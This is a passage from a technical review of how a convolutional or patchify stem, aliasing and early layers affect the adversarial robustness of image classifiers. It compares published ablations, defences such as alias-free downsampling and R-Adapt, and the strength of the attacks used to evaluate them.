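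| | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 70.2% | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| | ConvNeXt-T | patchify, 4×4 | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% |
| | ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% |
| Peng and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ResNet's, 64 filters | 56.1% | 30.6% | not reported |
| | ResNet-50 | ResNet's, 32 filters | 55.9% | 29.7% | not reported |
| | ResNet-50 | ResNet's, 96 filters | 57.3% | 32.1% | not reported |
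| | ResNet-50 | postponed downsampling | 57.1% | 33.1% | not reported |
| | ResNet-50 | 2×2 kernel, stride 2 | 56.4% | 31.9% | not reported |
| | ResNet-50 | 4×4 kernel, stride 4 (patchify) | 55.4% | 31.7% | not reported |
| | ResNet-50 | 4×4 kernel, stride 3 | 55.8% | 32.4% | not reported |
| | ResNet-50 | 4×4 kernel, stride 2 | 56.6% | 32.8% | not reported |
| | ResNet-50 | 4×4 kernel, stride 1 | 56.7% | 33.2% | not reported |

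Only figures from the same source are comparable, because the studies trained and tested their networks differently. Croce and Hein gave each network 16 epochs of adversarial training with a one-step attack, then tested it on 1,000 images with two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. Singh and colleagues trained for 300 epochs with a two-step attack and ran the full AutoAttack on 5,000 images. Peng and colleagues used fast one-step adversarial training and tested with ten-step PGD on the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images.

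ResNet's convolutional stem is a weak one. A patchify stem is about as robust against ℓ∞ attacks, scoring 0.7 points lower in Croce and Hein's test (seven images out of 1,000) and 1.1 points higher in Peng and colleagues', and it is far more robust against unseen ℓ2 attacks. The newer convolutional stems beat the patchify stem by 1 to 4 points on ℓ∞ and 10 to 13 on ℓ2. So a patchify stem can make a ResNet more robust, but can leave a ViT less robust than a newer convolutional stem would. The ℓ2 ranking combines two studies with different networks and training recipes, since neither group tested all three kinds of stem on one network.

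The old ResNet stem's weakness seems to come more from its max-pooling layer than from its large overlapping kernel. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, postponed downsampling, which keeps the 7×7 convolution and removes only the max-pooling, raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.5 points. Singh and colleagues gave ConvNeXt-T a stem with a 7×7 convolution of stride 2, followed by a 3×3 convolution where ResNet has its pooling layer. That network reached 38.8% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, about the same as with its patchify stem and far above ResNet-50's 16.7%, although the rest of the network also differed from ResNet-50.

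### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

Croce and Hein first made some of the changes separately and then accumulated them, ending at ConvNeXt-T.

| Network | ℓ∞ robust accuracy | ℓ2 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| with GELU only | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| with patchify stem only | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| with patchify stem and GELU | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| + depth-wise convolutions, wider layers | 35.0% | 38.2% |
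| + ConvNeXt's number of blocks per stage | 35.5% | 39.3% |
| + inverted bottleneck | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| + fewer activations and normalisations | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| + layer normalisation | 34.0% | 39.2% |
| + separate downsampling layers | 34.4% | 37.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T without layer scale | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% | 29.5% |

(A depth-wise convolution applies each filter to one channel only. An inverted bottleneck makes the middle of a block wider than its ends, and layer scale multiplies each block's output by learned factors.)

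The effects of GELU and the patchify stem on ℓ∞ robustness are not additive. GELU alone raised it by 1.5 points and the patchify stem alone lowered it by 0.7, but together they raised it by 5.3, more than half the gap between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T. The stem therefore adds nearly 4 points to a network that already has GELU, although testing the stem alone would have suggested that it does not improve ℓ∞ robustness.

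Robustness to the unseen ℓ2 attacks is also erratic. It fell by 10 points with the inverted bottleneck and recovered 8 with the next change, and layer scale alone lowered it by 7 points while improving ℓ∞ accuracy. Training was short, so single ℓ2 figures are somewhat uncertain. The jump from the patchify stem is easier to trust because it appears with and without GELU and with and without depth-wise convolutions.

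Longer training gave similar results. After 100 epochs, a ResNet-50 with GELU reached 36.7% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 19.2% against ℓ2 attacks. Adding the patchify stem and depth-wise convolutions raised these to 44.0% and 34.3%. The modified network trained against a slightly stronger attack, with up to three steps instead of two, because one-step training had failed on it. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains, since running all of AutoAttack lowered the scores by at most 0.3 points.

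Croce and Hein conjecture that a patchify stem helps against ℓ2 attacks by reducing the dimension of the problem. For a perturbation δ with d entries,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A perturbation's ℓ2 norm can be up to √d times its ℓ∞ norm, where d is the number of values in the input. This factor is about 388 for a 224×224 colour image, but only about 7 for a 4×4 colour square, which has 48 values. If the stem treats each square separately, the two norms are close within each square, and training against attacks bounded in one norm should also protect against attacks bounded in the other.

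They did not test this idea, and it is hard to reconcile with the other results. A 7×7 colour kernel covers 147 values, for which the factor is about 12, so small windows alone can't explain the difference between ResNet's stem and a patchify stem. The explanation must also depend on the patchify stem's squares being disjoint. But the newer convolutional stems have overlapping windows and are even more robust to ℓ2 attacks. Singh and colleagues leave the cause open.

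### How the gain depends on recipe and size

Singh and colleagues built up their training recipe in stages and swapped the stem at each stage. The table gives the convolutional stem's gain in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robust accuracy, in that order, in points.

| Network | Random start, light augmentation | + standard pre-training | + heavy augmentation | 300 epochs instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | +2.6 / +3.7 | +5.2 / +12.6 | +4.8 / +9.8 | +4.1 / +12.9 |
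| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | +1.8 / +19.2 | +2.9 / +7.9 | +3.6 / +10.7 | +1.7 / +12.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | +0.5 / +11.3 | +0.6 / 0.0 | +1.0 / +9.7 | +0.9 / +10.4 |

The first column gives the fairest comparison because both versions of each network start from random weights and train for the same 50 epochs. In the later columns, the convolutional versions had extra standard training. All three networks gained on both measures in the first column, which is good evidence that the stem itself is a cause of the gains.

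The ℓ2 gain from a convolutional stem depends on the training recipe, and for ConvNeXt-T at least one sensible recipe removed it. With pre-training and light augmentation, the patchify and convolutional versions both had 42.4% ℓ2 accuracy. Heavy augmentation lowered the patchify version to 38.1% and raised the convolutional one to 47.8%. The ℓ∞ gains vary less, but for ConvNeXt-T they never exceeded 1 point.

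Isotropic ConvNeXt also allows a rough comparison between the effects of the stem and self-attention. It has the same layout as a ViT, with a 14×14 grid throughout, but uses depth-wise convolutions instead of self-attention. Under the full recipe, switching between self-attention and depth-wise convolutions changed ℓ2 accuracy by about 1 point, while switching the stem changed it by about 13. Under the basic recipe, ViT-S had much higher ℓ2 accuracy than isotropic ConvNeXt when both used patchify stems (35.5% vs. 20.8%), but not when both used convolutional stems (39.2% vs. 40.0%). A comparison of only the patchify versions would probably have credited self-attention with an advantage that a few convolutions in the stem can also provide.

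These are small networks, though. The next table compares sizes after 50 epochs of adversarial training, with pre-training and heavy augmentation.

| Network | Weights (millions) | ℓ∞ gain | ℓ2 gain | ℓ1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 | +4.8 | +9.8 | +9.7 |
| ViT-M | 39 | +1.6 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| ViT-B | 87 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | +1.0 | +9.7 | +9.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | +0.1 | +7.0 | +6.1 |
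| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

The convolutional stem's gains against unseen attacks mostly disappear as the networks grow, and the larger ViTs did slightly worse with it against ℓ1 attacks. On ℓ2, ConvNeXt-B gained only 0.4 points with a two-layer stem and 1.5 with a third convolution added. The choice of stem may therefore matter much less for the largest models in the robustness rankings than the ViT-S result suggests.

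Singh and colleagues also tested the reverse swap on InternImage, a recent CNN whose filters can shift their sampling points. Replacing its convolutional stem with a patchify stem left ℓ∞ accuracy at 47.0% and lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 48.5% to 47.2%. This result is consistent with the other swaps, but the effect is much smaller than in ConvNeXt-T under the same recipe.

### Overlap, stride, kernel and width

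A convolutional stem differs from a patchify stem in several ways, and Peng and colleagues tried to separate two of them, the overlap between windows and how quickly the stem shrinks the image. As they reduced the stride of a 4×4 kernel from 4 to 1, neighbouring windows shared more pixels and ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 31.7% to 33.2%, gaining 0.4 to 0.7 points at each step. When they repeated the training of some related networks, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the overall trend is more certain than any single step.

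Reducing the stride both increases the overlap and slows the shrinking of the image. The 2×2 kernel with stride 2 helps separate these effects, because it shrinks the image more slowly than the 4×4 patchify stem but also has no overlap. It gained only 0.2 points, while widening the kernel to 4×4 at the same stride, which adds overlap, gained another 0.9 points. Most of the benefit here seems to come from the overlap, though the wider kernel also has more weights.

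However, overlap does not fully explain the stem's effect on ℓ2 robustness. Singh and colleagues gave ConvNeXt-T a single 7×7 convolution with stride 4, so that each output covered the same pixels as in their two-layer stem. This model's ℓ2 accuracy was 38.4%, hardly better than the 38.1% with the patchify stem and well below the 47.8% with the two-layer stem. Among two-layer stems, accuracy rose as the first kernel shrank, from 38.8% at 7×7 to 44.2% at 5×5 and 47.8% at 3×3.

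This sweep is weaker evidence for small kernels than it appears, because the new stems started from random weights on top of a pre-trained body. When Singh and colleagues first gave the 5×5 and 3×3 versions proper standard training, the difference between them became negligible, and they chose the 3×3 version because it needs less compute.

On ViT-S, kernel size made little difference to ℓ2 accuracy. Five convolutional designs, some with 7×7 kernels and stride 4, all reached between 45% and 46.5%, compared with 37.4% for the patchify stem. Their ℓ∞ accuracy varied more, from 39.3% to 43.3%. The design with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy halves the grid four times and doubles the number of filters each time. Designs that shrank the image faster, or used fewer filters in the middle layers, lost most of the ℓ∞ gain but kept the ℓ2 gain, so the two kinds of robustness probably depend on different properties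 of the stem.

The number of filters matters in ResNet-50 as well. Raising it from 64 to 96 improved ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.5 points and added only about 10,000 weights to a network of 26 million. Reducing it from 64 to 32 lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 0.9 points.

These gains shrink when other parts of the network improve first. Peng and colleagues made four changes to ResNet-50 in sequence, for a total gain of 9.1 points under PGD. A new stem with postponed downsampling and 96 filters added 1.0 point, although those two changes had added 2.5 and 1.5 when tried separately on the original network. Redistributing depth and width added 3.3 points, a smooth activation function added 3.2, and squeeze-and-excitation, which rescales each channel according to the content of the image, added 1.5.

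These stem comparisons use only PGD attacks, so gradient masking could explain some of the measured differences. After fuller adversarial training, the final network reached 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.0% for ResNet-50, but that result tests all four changes together.

### The opposite result after standard training

Shao and colleagues found that putting convolutions in front of a transformer made it easier to fool. They compared ViT-B/16 with a hybrid, ViT-B/16-Res, which builds its tokens from the feature maps of a ResNet-50 instead of from raw pixels. Both models were pre-trained on the same 14 million images and received only standard training. The hybrid was more accurate on clean images (84.0% versus 75.7%), but at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 its robust accuracy was lower under both PGD (45.5% versus 48.9%) and AutoAttack (27.7% versus 39.8%).

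Another hybrid, T2T-ViT-14, repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens into one before the main transformer blocks. Under PGD at the same radius, it kept 37.1% accuracy, while DeiT-S/16, a plain transformer of about the same size, kept 48.9%. T2T-ViT-24, a larger version with ten more transformer blocks, kept 47.7%. AutoAttack reduced the two hybrids to 12.9% and 20.8%.

Shao and colleagues suggest that these front ends help a network learn fine patterns such as edges and lines, which improve accuracy on clean images but are easy for an attacker to alter. This could also explain why the result reverses under adversarial training. If training penalises reliance on fragile patterns, a stem that picks up fine detail well may keep its benefits without making the network more vulnerable. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, and simpler differences between the experiments could also explain the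 reversal. The hybrid's front end is a deep network, not four small convolutions. The models are released checkpoints that differ in more than one component. The radius is about a sixteenth of the 4/255 used in the adversarial-training ablations.

The disagreement limits what those ablations can establish. *NERO-Net* (2026), which describes an evolutionary search for robust CNNs, criticises earlier architecture studies for focusing on adversarially trained networks, because this makes it hard to tell how robust a design is in itself. This objection applies to research on the stem. Its effect after adversarial training is well measured for small networks, but the evidence from standard training comes from comparisons between whole models.

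*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports a benchmark of 40 pre-trained networks that were adversarially fine-tuned on six datasets and tested with AutoAttack under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. Convolutional networks often did best, and hybrids of convolution and attention looked promising. These findings fit the results for convolutional stems better than Shao and colleagues' results for hybrids, as one would expect if adversarial training explains the disagreement. But the networks differ in more than their stems, so the benchmark is only weak evidence about the stem's effect.

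### Corruption robustness ranks the stems differently

The large patchify stem is more robust to damage that no attacker has optimised. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) gave four ResNet variants patchify stems with square patches 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide. They used standard training with DeiT's recipe and kept computation roughly equal. The table shows one variant, which has depth-wise convolutions. Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs repainted with misleading textures.

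| Stem | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C corruption error (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet's | 79.7% | 50.1 | 10.6% |
| Patchify, 4×4 | 79.6% | 51.2 | 11.4% |
| Patchify, 8×8 | 79.9% | 47.6 | 12.7% |
| Patchify, 16×16 | 78.5% | 44.3 | 17.0% |
| Four-layer convolutional | 79.6% | 48.4 | 16.2% |

The other four variants followed much the same pattern. The 4×4 stem raised corruption error slightly in three of them, and the 16×16 stem lowered it by 4 to 6 points in all four. The convolutional stem gave higher clean accuracy than the 16×16 stem but less resistance to corruption, and in two variants it was no better on ImageNet-C than ResNet's stem. In Singh and colleagues' adversarial tests, however, the convolutional stem was more robust than the 16×16 stem.

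The larger squares also changed the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues removed the downsampling between some stages to keep the final grid at the usual 7×7. With a 16×16 stem, the first three stages therefore all work on a 14×14 grid, whereas the first two stages of an ordinary ResNet work on 56×56 and 28×28 grids. The coarser grid, rather than the patchify operation, could explain part of the improvement.

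The max-pooling layer in ResNet's stem looks like a weakness here too. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compares max-pooling with average pooling in a 101-layer ResNet trained to recognise breeds of cats and dogs. Accuracy on clean test images was almost equal, at 84.8% with max-pooling and 84.3% with average pooling, but with noise added it was 51.0% and 56.3%. Using average pooling in all the later downsampling layers as well added only a marginal gain, so nearly all of the improvement came from the stem.

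## Why do the first layers matter?

Every perturbation enters a classifier through its first layers, the stem, and any part of the perturbation that the stem removes cannot affect later layers. How much gets through depends on which patterns the stem's filters respond to and how the stem shrinks the image.

A filter is a weighted sum like the one described earlier, so an ℓ∞ attacker can shift its output by ε times the sum of its absolute weights. For a blur over three neighbouring pixels, with weights [1/4, 1/2, 1/4], and an edge detector with weights [−1/2, 0, 1/2], that sum is 1, so the attacker can shift either output by ε. But on a smooth grey surface of brightness 0.5, the blur outputs 0.5 and the edge detector outputs 0. A perturbation of 4/255 can therefore change the blur's output by only about 3%, but it can make the edge detector respond to a faint edge that wasn't in the original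 image. If later layers react strongly to faint edges, they amplify this error.

### How subsampling disguises a fine pattern

Shrinking the image adds a second problem. A convolution with stride 2 gives the same result as a convolution with stride 1 followed by discarding every second output in each direction. Suppose an attacker adds this pattern to a row of pixels:

$$+\varepsilon,\; -\varepsilon,\; +\varepsilon,\; -\varepsilon,\; +\varepsilon,\; -\varepsilon,\;\dots$$

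It averages to zero and is the finest pattern the row can hold. Keeping every second pixel leaves +ε, +ε, +ε, which is a uniform brightening. This is aliasing. Blurring the row first with weights [1/4, 1/2, 1/4] prevents it, because at each +ε pixel the result is

$$\tfrac14(-\varepsilon) + \tfrac12(+\varepsilon) + \tfrac14(-\varepsilon) = 0$$

and the same cancellation happens at each −ε pixel.

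By the sampling theorem, a grid with s columns can represent only waves with fewer than s/2 cycles across the image. ResNet-50's first convolution reduces 224 columns to 112, which can represent only waves with fewer than 56 cycles. If its filters let through a wave of 100 cycles, that wave appears on the smaller grid as a wave of 12 cycles.

*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) describes an attack that exploits subsampling in a toy system, which computes horizontal differences in brightness with stride 2. The attacker changes the pixels that the subsampling keeps to control the output, and changes the discarded pixels to make the attack harder to see. The output looked completely different even though no pixel changed by more than 16/255.

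In a simple case, anti-aliasing helps against ℓ2 attacks but not against ℓ∞ ones. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker who wants to brighten every pixel of the downsampled image by ε can add ε to every input pixel, and a blur does not remove this change. Under an ℓ2 limit, aliasing lets the attacker use a smaller perturbation, because downsampling with stride 2 keeps only a quarter of the pixels, and changing only those takes half the Euclidean length of changing them all. If a blur comes first, the smallest change that brightens every remaining pixel by ε is to brighten the whole image by ε, so the required length doubles.

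Real stems filter the image before they subsample it. Training could in principle turn those filters into blurs, but it did not do so in a network that Ribeiro and Schön (2021) trained to tell oscillations of different frequencies apart, in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*. The network succeeded even though more than half of the frequency components in its intermediate signals were aliased. One likely reason is that two waves that look identical in one channel can differ in another. A ViT-B token, for instance, has 768 numbers, as many as the 16×16 colour square it represents, so a patchify stem can subsample heavily without losing any detail.

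### Removing the aliasing

If aliasing were a main cause of adversarial vulnerability, networks without it should be much harder to fool. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues designed a downsampling layer that removes aliasing exactly (*FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, 2022). The layer takes the Fourier transform of each feature map, keeps only the frequencies that the smaller grid can represent, and transforms back. They used it throughout the network, so their results are not specific to the stem.

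With standard training on CIFAR-10, the new layer raised a small ResNet's accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 7.2% to only 10.0%. Grabinski and colleagues concluded that removing aliasing does not make a network robust without adversarial training.

*Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) extended the test to ImageNet and added a smooth window (ASAP) to the frequency cut-off, because a sharp cut-off leaves ripples around edges. For models with standard training, the table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. APGD is the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, and it sets its step sizes automatically.

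| Network | Downsampling | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | usual | 75.9% | 36.0% | 0.07% |
| ResNet-50 | alias-free | 77.1% | 59.1% | 0.53% |
| ResNet-50 | alias-free, ASAP | 77.1% | 57.7% | 0.67% |
| ResNet-101 | usual | 77.3% | 38.7% | 0.04% |
| ResNet-101 | alias-free | 78.2% | 58.5% | 1.26% |
| ResNet-101 | alias-free, ASAP | 78.1% | 59.6% | 1.32% |

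Alias-free downsampling leaves nearly all of the vulnerability in place under APGD, although it looks like a large improvement under the one-step attack. The usual networks were released checkpoints and the others were newly trained, so small differences in the table mean little, but this hardly affects the conclusion. Robustness to image corruption did improve. With ASAP, ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 40.8% to 50.8%.

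The most striking AutoAttack results come from a low-compute form of adversarial training that uses a single gradient step per image. It is prone to catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its robustness to stronger ones. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues trained networks this way with several downsampling layers, then ran AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Downsampling | Small ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Small ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
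|---|---|---|---|
| usual | 0.0% | 0.1% | 11.1% |
| usual, training stopped early | 3.8% | 28.5% | 10.9% |
| blur before subsampling | 0.1% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| wavelet pooling | 5.9% | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| alias-free | 36.7% | 38.4% | 15.4% |

On CIFAR-10, all the other networks collapsed except the wide one whose training stopped early. The CIFAR-100 networks did not collapse, and the gain over the usual layer was only 4.3 points. The 2023 paper repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same small ResNet and a different training schedule, under which the usual network did not collapse. That network scored 32.5% under PGD, compared with 33.2% for both alias-free versions. So most of the jump from 0% to 36.7% comes from preventing a training failure. When training works, aliasing seems to lower the score by a few points at most.

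Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba reported larger gains from changing only the structure. They added a blur before each subsampling step, temporarily enlarged the feature maps around each activation function, and replaced ReLU with a version that first shifts each channel so that at least 60% of its values are not set to zero. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, with their strongest ℓ2 setting in the last column.

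| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Blurred input only | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 22.3% |
| Adversarial training, first two blocks anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 62.6% | 39.5% | 38.3% |

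In the adversarially trained networks, anti-aliasing raised robustness to ℓ2 attacks by 16 points and slightly lowered robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, much as the simple case above would suggest. The early layers mattered most. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba anti-aliased the blocks one after another, starting from the input, the first two or three of the five gave close to the full benefit in nearly all their tests.

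It is less clear that aliasing explains the gains. On ResNet-50, the blurs alone did much worse than the blurs combined with the modified ReLU. The modified ReLU lets more values through, which also makes it more nearly linear, and that could help for reasons unrelated to aliasing. The only iterative attack tested was PGD. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that gradient masking is not a concern because their layers are differentiable, but a differentiable network can still have gradients too small to be useful, as in the earlier example of multiplying all the scores by 1,000.

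Ribeiro and Schön attacked a ResNet-34 with 100-step PGD and measured the share of aliased frequency components at seven downsampling points. This share was only slightly higher for adversarial images than for clean ones, and they doubted that aliasing was the main weakness the attack exploited. The result does not settle the question, because a perturbation could do its damage through components that are already aliased in the clean image. But together with the ImageNet results, it suggests that aliasing is at most a contributing cause.

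### Where adversarial training puts its changes

Another line of work examines which layers make robust networks robust. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided ResNets and VGGs (an older family of CNNs) into six modules. They reset some of the modules in a network with standard training and retrained only those on adversarial examples. Conversely, they retrained parts of a robust network on clean images.

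Siddiqui and Breuel found that a CIFAR-10 network was robust only if its early layers had been trained on adversarial examples. Retraining only the later layers did not help, and retraining the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness. In a layer-by-layer test on ResNet-18, the first layer gave the largest gain, and smaller gains continued until about the seventh. On ImageNet, the middle modules also mattered. The experiments used 200-step PGD rather than AutoAttack, which is reasonable for ranking layers but leaves the exact robust accuracies uncertain.

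*Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) also suggests that the first layers matter. Injecting adversarial noise into the first few hidden layers of a VGG-16 during training improved robustness, while the deeper layers contributed less.

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, converts images and captions to vectors and matches them, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish". In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the standard CLIP, with a vision transformer as its image encoder, and an adversarially fine-tuned copy called FARE. Starting at the input, they replaced the standard model's modules one after another with FARE's and measured robust accuracy after each replacement.

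On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, the standard model scored 0% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Replacing only the embedding layer, CLIP's patchify stem, raised this to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the many remaining modules added little. The pattern was the same on four other datasets and with a second fine-tuned model, TeCoA.

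Nie and colleagues then took the Fourier transform of the embedding layer's filters to see what had changed in those two modules. FARE's magnitudes were larger than the standard model's at low frequencies and mostly similar or smaller at high ones, so fine-tuning had shifted the stem towards low-pass filtering.

The output of FARE's first attention module had become almost independent of the image. Nie and colleagues compared the module's output for a plain white picture with its output for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in the standard model. For pairs of different photographs, it was 0.985 in FARE and 0.37 in the standard model. FARE's first attention layer also concentrated on blank or bright background areas instead of objects.

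An attention layer with nearly constant output can pass on little of a perturbation. The image still reaches later layers because a transformer adds each attention layer's output to the tokens that layer received. The similarity figures are limited evidence of constant output, since two vectors that share one large component can have a similarity of 0.95 and still differ in ways that later layers can use.

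Nie and colleagues suggest that white areas are a safe place to look because a small perturbation changes bright pixels by a negligible proportion. This explanation is less convincing than the measurement, because the embedding layer is linear, so a change of −4/255 moves its output by the same amount on a white pixel as on a grey one. An attacker cannot brighten a white pixel but can still darken it.

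Replacing more of the later layers with FARE's gradually lowered both clean and robust accuracy on flower photographs, which were not part of FARE's fine-tuning data. Nie and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting to ImageNet.

### R-Adapt and the attacks behind it

These findings led Nie and colleagues to R-Adapt, a defence that leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged and adds two parts at the input end. The first is a Gaussian low-pass filter that multiplies each frequency at distance D from zero by

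$$\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2D_0^2}\right), \qquad D_0 = 40$$

In an image 224 pixels wide, this filter keeps 61% of a wave with 40 cycles and only 2% of one with 112. The second part replaces the first attention module's output h with αA + βh, where A is a fixed set of vectors called the anchor. In one version, A is FARE's response to a white image, with α = 1.2 and β = 0, so the module's output is the same for every image. A training-free version takes A from the standard CLIP. R-Adapt⁺ optimises A on 2,000 adversarial images.

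The table gives averages over 16 datasets at 4/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, training-free | 66.2% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5% | 53.8% | 55.6% |
| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0% | 53.5% | 57.2% |

Nie and colleagues also applied R-Adapt⁺ to LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images. When an attack used perturbations of up to 16/255 to try to change which object the model reported, R-Adapt⁺ raised the share of correct captions from 21.3% to 85.3%.

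If the figures for R-Adapt⁺ were right, its blur and fixed set of vectors would rival the best adversarial training. Its reported ImageNet accuracy is 66.9% on clean images and 64.0% under attack. After full adversarial training, the leading Swin-L in the March 2025 RobustBench list reached 59.7% under attack at the same radius, a drop of 19 points from its clean accuracy, compared with 3 for R-Adapt⁺.

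Several details suggest that the attacks were too weak. The main results are labelled "AutoAttack" but come from APGD alone. Nie and colleagues report the other three attacks separately instead of combining all four. Against the training-free version, ordinary PGD did more damage than APGD, which should normally be stronger. FAB left the undefended CLIP with 27.7% accuracy at both 2/255 and 4/255, although PGD had reduced it to zero. C&W, another standard attack, was exactly as successful against R-Adapt⁺ at 4/255 as at 2/255. Athalye and colleagues listed several warning signs, and one of them is that a larger radius doesn't make an attack more successful.

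The separate tests of R-Adapt's parts are hard to believe for the same reason. On Caltech256, the low-pass filter alone raised robust accuracy from 0% to 57.5%, the anchor alone to 44.2%, and both together to 82.5%. A fixed blur has simple, exact gradients, so an attacker can account for it and put the perturbation into the frequencies the blur lets through. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's tests, blurring the input left ResNet-50 with 4.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this radius, and 0.2% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Nie and colleagues report no attack designed for R-Adapt.

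The module replacement results need the same caution, because they also rely on APGD. Nie and colleagues do not specify whether they generated new perturbations for each hybrid. If they reused those made for the standard CLIP, part of the jump to 55.0% would only show that those perturbations transfer poorly to a model with a different stem. They also do not mention normalising the results, for example by dividing by clean accuracy or testing only images that CLIP already classifies correctly, either of which would raise the percentages. Taken at face value, 80.7% is close to the standard model's 88.1% on clean Caltech256 images, which means very few attacks succeeded. The early modules may well still matter under a stronger attack, since Siddiqui and Breuel found something similar in CNNs, but the percentages probably would not hold.

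### Location and cause

Even with perfect attacks, replacing a module would show where a trained network's robustness lies, but not what made the original network vulnerable. A small example shows how the two can differ.

Take a classifier whose first layer copies the image unchanged and whose second layer computes the score w·x. Suppose the weights w alternate between large positive and large negative values from one pixel to the next. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by ε‖w‖₁, and the fault lies entirely in the second layer. Now replace the copying layer with a blur B. The worst shift becomes

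$$\varepsilon\,\lVert B^{\top} w\rVert_1$$

which is close to zero, because blurring the alternating weights cancels them. A replacement experiment would place all of the robustness in the first layer, although the original first layer did nothing wrong.

Adversarial training may work in a similar way. When Siddiqui and Breuel retrained the early layers with the later ones frozen, the early layers could learn to remove exactly the patterns the later layers overreacted to. Coppola and Lee's channel replacements also show where the damage occurs but not what causes it.

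The stem comparisons in the previous section tested for a cause, but mostly with adversarial training. Defences that rebuild only the front of a network and then use standard training come closer to testing why networks are vulnerable without adversarial training.

### A fixed frequency transform

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the first layers of several CNNs with a discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG compression. The transform divides the image into 8×8-pixel squares and describes each by the strengths of 64 wave patterns per colour, giving 192 numbers per square. It works like a patchify stem with fixed weights.

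As a control, Liao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 whose stem had the same shape but learned weights, then replaced some of its filters with the fixed cosine ones. The table shows results on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, after standard training. The attack is 100-step PGD.

| First layer | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 learned filters | 79.6% | 47.2% | 5.8% |
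| 3 lowest-frequency cosine filters, rest learned | 79.4% | 65.8% | 26.4% |
| Lowest quarter cosine, rest learned | 78.6% | 66.0% | 30.8% |
| Highest quarter cosine, rest learned | not reported | 54.4% | 10.1% |
| All 192 cosine filters | 80.8% | 67.2% | 31.2% |

Three of the 192 filters produced most of the gain. The lowest-frequency cosine filter is constant, so it measures the average brightness of its square in one colour.

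The cosine transform keeps all the information in the image. It rotates the 64 values of each square into 64 new values and preserves the Euclidean length of any perturbation. Its benefit must therefore come from replacing learned filters that amplify perturbations, or from its effect on what the rest of the network learns. The experiment is good evidence that the weights a patchify stem learns in standard training contribute to adversarial vulnerability, at least in a small network at these radii.

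The choice of attacks limits what these results can show. Liao and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and their larger radius is less than 3/255. When they attacked the cosine values directly, the accuracy of the Imagenette networks with the fixed layer fell below 9% at the smaller setting, although that attack has a much looser threat model, allowing pixel changes of up to 0.122.

### A larger first layer

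Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025), in *First Line of Defense*, kept the first layer trainable and made it much bigger. Their Adversarial Noise Filter has 15×15 kernels and 256 filters, followed by 5×5 max-pooling. They reasoned that a large kernel averages over more pixels and so smooths out noise.

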